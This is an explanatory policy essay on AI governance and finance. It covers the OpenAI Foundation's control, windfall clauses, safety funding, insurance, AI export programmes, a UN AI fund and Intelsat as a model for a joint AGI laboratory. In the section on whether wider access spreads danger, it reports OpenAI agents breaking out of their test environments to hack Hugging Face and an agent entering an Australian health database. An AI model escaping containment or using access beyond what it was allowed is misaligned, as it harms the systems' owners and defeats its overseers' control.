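A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. According to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the foundation received shares worth about $130 billion in the company's October 2025 reorganisation. It owns about 26% of the business, but its control comes from a separate share that lets it appoint and remove every director. *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026) points out that the foundation could sell the whole 26% and still choose the board.

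The Foundation also has more direct power over models than Anthropic's trustees do. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) explains that when the company makes safety and security decisions, it must consider only its mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits everyone. Aguilar and Bracy object that the company's articles don't define those decisions. Managers could therefore describe a hurried launch as a commercial matter.

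It is harder to judge whether the committee would use its power. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides first whether a model is safe enough, and that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Those directors must oversee decisions they helped to make. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

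In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, which it had the right to do. Employees threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. A later review found that the board had acted because it no longer trusted him, not over AI safety. But the episode showed that the board's formal power gave it little control when employees could leave and investors supported them.

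The success came in 2025, when OpenAI dropped a plan to turn its non-profit into something close to a grant-making charity with little control over the business. OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in charge after the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who enforce charity law, reviewed the plan. This is the clearest case of one of these structures changing a major decision, and it depended on public officials who could take the company to court.

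That protection may not last. Fortune quotes a warning that OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price. OpenAI filed its draft listing documents confidentially in June, according to Fortune (2026), so the public couldn't check how it described the Foundation's powers to investors.

### Promising away extreme profits

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). A company might sign because it probably won't have to pay and the promise could win it goodwill now.

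The clause sets its thresholds as shares of world output so that they rise as the economy grows. The rates below are illustrative and based on world output of $120 trillion a year.

| Part of the company's yearly profit | Share of world output | Share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% |
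| Above $12 trillion | Above 10% | 50% |

Alphabet made a profit of $132.2 billion in 2025, so it would owe 1% of the $12.2 billion above $120 billion. That is $122 million, less than a thousandth of its profit. If Bramble ever made $2 trillion in a year, it would owe 1% of the $1.08 trillion between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion, plus 20% of the remaining $800 billion, for a total of $170.8 billion. If Bramble thinks there is one chance in a thousand of such a year, the promise has an expected cost of about $171 million. That cost rises as such a year becomes more likely, so a company is most likely to sign while the windfall still seems remote.

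The promise would be hard to enforce. Bramble could spend its income on data centres and report little profit, or move the profit into a company that never signed. Shareholders could sue the directors for giving away so much, though this is less of a threat to a benefit corporation. Someone must also be able to sue Bramble if it doesn't pay. A contract with a named charity would help, but a company earning over 1% of world output might be able to get the law changed.

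OpenAI has already dropped a promise that worked like a windfall clause. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit. The 2025 reorganisation removed the caps and gave the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares, plus a right to more if OpenAI's value rises far enough. The Foundation gained shares it could sell immediately, but lost its claim to nearly everything in the most extreme case, which is the case windfall clauses are designed for.

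In October 2026, Anthropic announced a plan to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a fund that can give to non-profits or support its mission in other ways. Accounting tricks can't reduce a gift of shares as they can a pledge of profits. But The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 5% Fund Is Subject to Stockholder Approval* (2026), from a machine-run news site, points out that shareholders must first approve the plan, and that the announcement left out who would govern the fund and what would trigger further steps of 2%.

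### Money for safety work

Some investors fund AI laboratories because they care about safety, but their shares can later pass to owners with different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on risks from AI, led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. FTX, whose founder also gave money to AI safety, later bought a stake in Anthropic. After FTX went bankrupt, part of that stake went to an Abu Dhabi investor.

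Some private investors fund companies that sell AI security services. Irregular, which tests AI models for security weaknesses, raised $80 million in 2025 from investors including Sequoia Capital. Venture funds can finance this work because AI laboratories will pay for it, so donations for it would mostly replace venture money.

Philanthropy makes more difference to research that nobody can sell. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research on AI safety. That was a dollar for every $10,500 that large American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure that year. The OpenAI Foundation could give far more. Its first commitment is $25 billion for health and for protecting society from AI risks, though it has not published how the money will be split between them.

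Few investors are known to make funding depend on a safety check. In 2023 more than 30 venture firms signed voluntary commitments, drawn up by the non-profit Responsible Innovation Labs, to encourage the start-ups they fund to assess and test their AI for risks. The firms face no penalty for investing in a start-up that refuses. No leading laboratory has published an investment agreement that requires it to pass a safety test before it receives the money.

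### Insurers and lenders

An insurer has a direct interest in preventing accidents because it pays for them. It can charge careful companies less, or refuse to cover careless ones. Suppose the law required Bramble to carry $300 million of insurance against claims from other people after a theft of its model. The security measures from the earlier example would make a theft five percentage points less likely over ten years, so the insurer could cut Bramble's total premiums over that period by $15 million. But without the discount, the measures would cost Bramble $120 million more than they save it, so the insurance would have to cover $2.4 billion for the discount to close that gap.

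Insurers have been reluctant to offer anything close to that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another source put the figure much lower. In November the paper reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An exclusion gives a company some reason to be careful, because the company must bear its own losses, but it also removes the insurer as an outside inspector.

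A few insurers do inspect the models they cover. Armilla, a Canadian company working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, has sold cover for chatbot errors since 2025. It assesses the model first, and the policy pays if performance later falls well below the assessed level. If a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time drops to 85%, the customer can claim. Insurers can price this cover because such mistakes are common enough to measure, but they have no record of past AI catastrophes to use in pricing cover for future ones.

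Lenders watch for risks to repayment rather than risks to safety. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, broke the terms of a $7.6 billion loan in 2024 by using the money to expand into western Europe, according to the Financial Times. Its lenders, led by the investment firm Blackstone, could have demanded early repayment but waived the breach. The loan terms protected their claim on CoreWeave's chips and cash, and the lenders had no financial reason to ask what customers did with the chips.

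A lender that cared about safety could offer a lower interest rate for passing a security test, as some banks already do for meeting climate targets. A discount of 0.05 percentage points on a $1 billion loan would save Bramble $500,000 a year. That might pay for the test, but not for $170 million of security measures.

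## Must a country choose between national advantage and broad access?

A country that leads in AI can keep its best models at home, sell them abroad, share ownership of them, or help other countries build their own. It does not have to pick only one of these, though governments often argue as if it did. It can grant some kinds of access to AI with little harm to its security.

### Five kinds of access

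| Access to | What the recipient can do | Can the owner take it back? | Conflict with security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Send requests to a model on the owner's machines | Yes, at once | Some misuse, which the owner can watch for |
| Weights | Run, copy and alter the model | No | Severe for a dangerous model, because anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards |
| Computing power | Run models or train new ones | Easily if the recipient rents the chips, hardly at all if it owns them | Small for a few hundred chips, serious for a few hundred thousand |
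| Profits | Spend the money | Only future payments | Almost none, unless the recipient is an adversary |
| Decisions | Vote on releases, prices or new members | Only as the agreement allows | Can help or harm |

Suppose Bramble, the invented AI company, has a model that finds security holes in software. If a foreign hospital uses the model remotely while it runs on Bramble's machines, Bramble can let the hospital examine its own programs, refuse requests to examine anyone else's, and close the account if someone misuses it. If Bramble hands over the weights, it can do none of this, and a thief who breaks into the hospital gets the model too. Paying the hospital's government 1% of Bramble's profits would be safer than either form of access.

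Rights over decisions are harder to judge. A foreign government with a veto over Bramble's releases might stop a dangerous model, or it might hold up an urgent repair while it bargains over trade. It would also want to see test results before voting, and a spy could learn a good deal from those about how to use the model in an attack.

### Using a lead to buy time

Anthropic argued in its May 2026 policy paper that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. The US government acts on a similar view when it limits chip exports and proposes to ban investment in Chinese AI. The best reason for this policy is that a lead gives a careful developer time. A developer three months ahead of every foreign rival can spend one month testing a new model and another helping banks and hospitals fix the security flaws the model finds, and still release it first. Without a lead, the developer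 falls further behind with every week of testing. Hostile armies also lack the best hacking tools for as long as the lead lasts.

A government seeking a lead in AI would pay to guard model weights, build data centres and power plants at home, and catch chip smugglers. But a lead doesn't improve safety if developers don't use the extra time it gives them. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). If American laboratories race each other as hard as they would race China, being ahead of China gives them little extra time for testing.

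### Selling American AI abroad

The US Commerce Department wants other countries to build on American technology. William Kimmitt, its under secretary for international trade, said in the department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies".

Trump ordered the export programme in July 2025. Companies form a group and offer a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security software and cloud services (Steptoe, *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*). If the government accepts the package, the companies get federal loans, government investment and faster export licences (Axios, *How Trump's planned AI exports program works*, 2025). The Commerce Department took proposals from April to June 2026 and received 78, according to its *Commerce Statement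 on Application Conclusion* (2026). It has not announced an approved package since.

There are stronger reasons for the programme than selling more chips. Foreign sales help pay for the next generation of American models. A ministry that has trained its staff on American software has a reason to buy American again, and the seller can require the ministry to protect the equipment. If the ministry bought from China instead, Washington could set no conditions. A country that likes the American offer but can't afford it might accept if it could get a cheap loan.

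The Chinese government also courts developing countries. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills (2026) in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*. Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models, which any government can use without asking Beijing or signing a contract.

American officials have made their offer of AI exports less attractive by showing foreign buyers how quickly they can cut off access. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The order lasted until June 30th, which was also the deadline for companies to propose export packages.

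### Sharing AI for fairness and legitimacy

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, says the future of AI can't be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" (eTrade for all, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*). One of his reasons is legitimacy. AI will affect people in countries that have had no part in discussing it. He said that 111 of the countries that joined the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 had never before been part of a discussion about AI (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

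Sharing may also make AI safer. A UN-backed scientific panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in a creole, testers in Barbados might notice what testers in California would probably miss.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI to help countries with little AI capacity build more. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025) sets out how the fund would work. The paper sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity (tier 0) to those that develop leading models (tier 4). The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and spend two to four years moving a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1. Each country would get trained staff, some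 computing power, datasets, existing models to adapt and help with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

A committee of donors, UN agencies and representatives of the recipients would run the fund, and independent experts would assess the proposals. This would give poorer countries a formal say in the decisions, but because all contributions are voluntary, a large donor that dislikes a decision could give less next time.

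A $3 billion fund would hardly threaten anyone's lead in AI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend that much on equipment and buildings in about 32 hours. Divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, the money would give each country $33 million. If a country spent half of its share on renting chips at $2 an hour, it would get about eight million chip-hours, slightly less than the Swiss universities used to develop Apertus. That is plenty for adapting and testing models, but far too little to train a frontier model.

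#### Where the money might come from

The UN's report suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. To raise $3 billion, they would need $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher one. The report's model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. The platforms' donations would be voluntary, so they might well raise less.

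Another option is to issue bonds like those that pay for vaccines. Donor countries promise money over 10 to 20 years, and investors lend against those promises so that the fund can spend at once. This works well for vaccines, because a child vaccinated today may be protected for life, but badly for chips, which are nearly worthless after about eight years. Donors could still be paying a decade after the chips were discarded. Bonds would make more sense for power lines or university departments.

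Development banks offer larger sums, but mostly as loans. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in five countries in October 2026, aiming to mobilise about $1 billion a year. The UN's report argues for grants mainly because it finds that the least-equipped countries struggle to borrow from private investors at all. It also warns that several recent announcements of AI money for poorer countries did not identify who would pay.

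### What the Paris Call and the UN appeal would pay for

Two international appeals in November 2026 produced promises about safety but committed nobody to a sum of money.

The leaders of nine countries, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, signed the Paris Call on 9 November with the heads of nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the full text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build ways of shutting models down. Governments and companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents and publish non-sensitive test results. The text names no fund, budget or payer for this work, so presumably each signer covers its own costs. The French safety group CeSIA says that the Call lacks means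 of enforcement, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

French President Emmanuel Macron said two weeks later that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. He also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before they can sell in a country, a rule the Call does not contain. Such a rule would give the promises more force than a small fund could, because a company would risk losing a whole market.

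Guterres asked countries at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks and to finish it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing document called for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that several countries could share, but neither proposal included an amount.

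The Global AI Fund is still a proposal. In July, The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reported that Guterres would soon present recommendations for it. He was still promoting the idea in Bridgetown. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find donors.

### A laboratory with several owners

Some researchers want several countries to own advanced AI together. The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically useful mental work. He thinks most of the benefit would come from a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship.

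A monopoly could end the race that makes laboratories hurry, and shared ownership could keep one president from controlling the result. Such a monopoly would go further than Senator Sanders's fund, which would own half of each American laboratory but leave them competing with one another and with China. Member states would have to pay for chips, power and researchers, and probably also compensate the companies they replaced, of which Anthropic alone was worth $1.5 trillion at its listing.

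The other members' influence then depends on the voting rules. According to a forum summary of MacAskill's plan, votes would be proportional to equity, and the United States would hold 52%. If a simple majority were enough for every decision, the other members would share the profits but could never outvote the United States. They would need a rule requiring more than a simple majority for the decisions they care about most. MacAskill models his approach to this on a 1960s satellite company.

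### How Intelsat divided its votes

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States, western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's rules in detail.

Each member's share of the votes depended on how much international telephone traffic it was expected to send. Members put up the capital, paid for the service they used, and received a return on their investment. The United States began with 61% of the votes, the Europeans with 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia with 8.5% between them. New members could take at most 17% of the votes, and each founder's share would shrink in proportion, so the American share could fall no lower than 0.83 × 61%, or 50.6%. Forethought puts the initial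 American share at 60.1%, but that looks like a mistake, because admitting new members could then have cost the United States its majority.

The United States could block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members reached no agreement within 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with those three countries even if all of Europe objected. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

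The Europeans accepted these terms because they couldn't yet build a rival system, and because the Americans promised to renegotiate. New rules that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the satellites, and gave every member state one vote in a separate assembly. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the network, lost that job by 1979.

### The same rules for three countries

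Suppose three countries, Arden, Belmar and Corin, build an AI laboratory for $100 billion. Arden has the best technology and expects to use the most computing time.

| | Arden | Belmar | Corin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of use | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Capital | $60 billion | $28 billion | $12 billion |
| Votes at the start | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Share of use after five years | 45% | 39% | 16% |
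| Votes after five years, with a 40% cap | 40% | 41.5% | 18.5% |

Releasing a new model counts as an important decision, so it needs Arden's votes plus 12.5%. Belmar has enough votes to supply this and Corin falls just short, so Belmar can block a release and Corin can't. For the yearly budget, the requirement falls to 8.5% after 60 days. Arden can then pass the budget with Corin's help, so Belmar can delay it by only two months. Corin has lost its influence over releases because of a gap of half a percentage point in expected use, so it would have a strong reason to dispute the forecast. The Americans benefited from Intelsat's forecast partly because it counted long-distance domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii.

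Matching each member's share of the capital to its share of the use also removes most quarrels about price, because no member can then profit by overcharging another. If the laboratory charges its members $20 billion a year and costs $12 billion to run, Belmar pays 28% of the charges, or $5.6 billion, and gets back 28% of the $8 billion profit, or $2.24 billion. Its net cost is $3.36 billion. If the laboratory doubles its charges, Belmar pays $11.2 billion and gets back $7.84 billion, so its net cost stays the same.

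After five years the other two countries have caught up somewhat, and the shares no longer match each country's use. If the laboratory is still worth $100 billion, Arden sells 15% of it for $15 billion, with Belmar paying $11 billion and Corin $4 billion. The 40% cap then reduces Arden's vote by another five percentage points. If the other two divide these equally, Belmar ends up with more votes than Arden, despite having less capital and less use. Intelsat could cap the American vote without this result because it had dozens of smaller members. A project with three members would need a higher cap or none.

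### How AI differs from satellites

Intelsat shows that a leading country can share control of an important technology and still get most of what it wants. The network covered the whole world by 1969, five years after the founding agreement. The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Forethought claims only that Intelsat is a good model if countries want a joint AGI project, not that such a project is desirable.

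The most serious difference between Intelsat and a shared AI project is that an AI model is easier to copy. Intelsat's members had free access to its inventions and technical data but still needed a rocket to put up a satellite of their own, whereas a country that receives a model's weights needs only chips to run it. An AI project could give its members use of the model, a share of the profits and votes while keeping the weights in a few guarded places, but members would then have to trust whoever controlled the weights.

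Copying would also undermine the rule that ties votes to use. Intelsat could measure use by counting telephone calls, but if members ran copies of a model on their own machines, the project couldn't tell how much each one used it. If they all used central machines, a government could gain votes by running computations it didn't need.

Military use was easier to separate from civilian use for Intelsat than it is for AI. The armed forces built their own satellites for classified messages, whereas the same AI model may plan a delivery route or an attack. Even with this separation, American export rules kept Intelsat from learning much about the military technology. Forethought suggests admitting a few trusted allies with full technical access and a larger group with more limited rights. This would be safer, but countries in the second group might feel that they were customers and not partners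 in the project.

Governments also owned far more of the technology in the 1960s. The US government had developed much of it, and private companies needed government rockets to launch satellites. Private companies now own almost all the advanced chips and the leading models. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors, about $2 billion in today's money, which would barely pay for a few days of Amazon's building programme.

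A joint AI project is easier to imagine in one respect, because U.S. allies have more to bargain with now than Europe had in 1964. The United States could have built the satellites alone, but it can't yet make the most advanced AI chips without Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines.

### How long does a lead last?

A country gains much less by keeping its models at home if foreigners can soon download something just as good. Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) and found that the best model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese, so an American ban on sharing weights wouldn't have kept it from anyone. The best American open model was about six months behind.

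The gap is wider in some dangerous fields. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. In that time, a bank can repair many of the security holes that the newest models can find, if it or its suppliers can use those models. So the best use of a lead in this field may be to give defenders, including foreign ones, early access while keeping the weights secret.

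The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. Suppose one finishes a model four months before releasing it. A government with access to the unreleased version would then be seven months ahead of the public open models rather than three. But developers of open models also have unreleased ones in progress, and outsiders don't know how far along those are. A short lead would matter much more if a laboratory could use its newest model to speed up its own research, because the gap might then grow.

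The public evidence suggests that secrecy delays rivals by months rather than years. That delay is useful for repairs and testing, but it is a weak basis for a plan to stay permanently ahead of China.

### Does wider access spread danger?

Restricting access doesn't keep other countries safe from the leading country's models. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes both cases. OpenAI had not published these agents' weights, and the harm did not require a foreign government to misuse them.

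These cases support giving other countries the right to be warned, to test models and to ask for compensation, but not giving everyone the weights. If the agents' weights had been public, OpenAI couldn't have shut down the copies. The signers of the Paris Call, including the open-model publishers Mistral and Hugging Face, acknowledged that people can remove a model's safeguards and that this is a risk.

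The answer depends largely on what the model can do. Publishing the weights of a model like Apertus adds little danger, but it would be reckless to publish a model that can take over a power company's network until most power companies have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit. Few advocates of wider access ask for that, and the UN's proposed fund would mostly help countries adapt existing models.

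### Loyal customers or future rivals?

Countries that depend on a supplier make concessions to it. G42, the Emirati AI company, removed Huawei equipment and sold its Chinese investments when it needed American chips and approval. Many developing countries joined Intelsat, and Forethought thinks this increased American cultural influence over them.

But Intelsat's customers left once they could. Its original rules allowed no regional systems, but the 1973 agreement allowed them, and by the 1980s Intelsat was competing with European and Arab networks. The early dependence gave the Americans more than a decade of near-monopoly, but it didn't make Europe give up its own space industry.

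Dependence on American AI models may end sooner than dependence on American chips, because a government that has the chips to run an open model can switch to one in weeks. Chips are harder to replace, so an American export package will keep a customer dependent mainly through them. Macron told the UN in September that every region should develop its own computing power and language models. Europe's planned gigafactories are partly an attempt to do this, though they will run on American chips.

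Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, would make dependence easier to accept by giving the buyer some control. At the Bridgetown summit she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and that a laboratory whose agent hacked a Barbadian bank should have to pay. She wants the right to cut off a model to be a condition of sale. This condition would place little burden on an honest seller and would improve security in both countries. A small country might not get such terms alone, but several buying together could.

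### Would a leader accept limits?

The United States accepted limits in 1964 under little pressure. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and it needed other governments' consent for ground stations and radio frequencies. It also expected its technical lead to shrink, so it gave up later influence in return for speed and control at the start. A leader that expects its advantage to grow would have less reason to accept such limits.

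The current US government has refused anything similar. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. At the Security Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international talks must not "drift toward global governance". Neither the US nor the Chinese government originally signed the Paris Call.

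The two governments made a narrow agreement on AI incidents in 2026. Warning a rival about a runaway system doesn't require either side to share a model, slow down or give anyone a vote, and each would want the warning if the other's system were spreading. A jointly owned laboratory would require the leading country to do all three. The United States and its allies took two years to get from an American law to the founding of Intelsat in the 1960s, even with a president who wanted the agreement. A joint AI project could take at least as long, and the leading laboratories may release several generations of models in that time.
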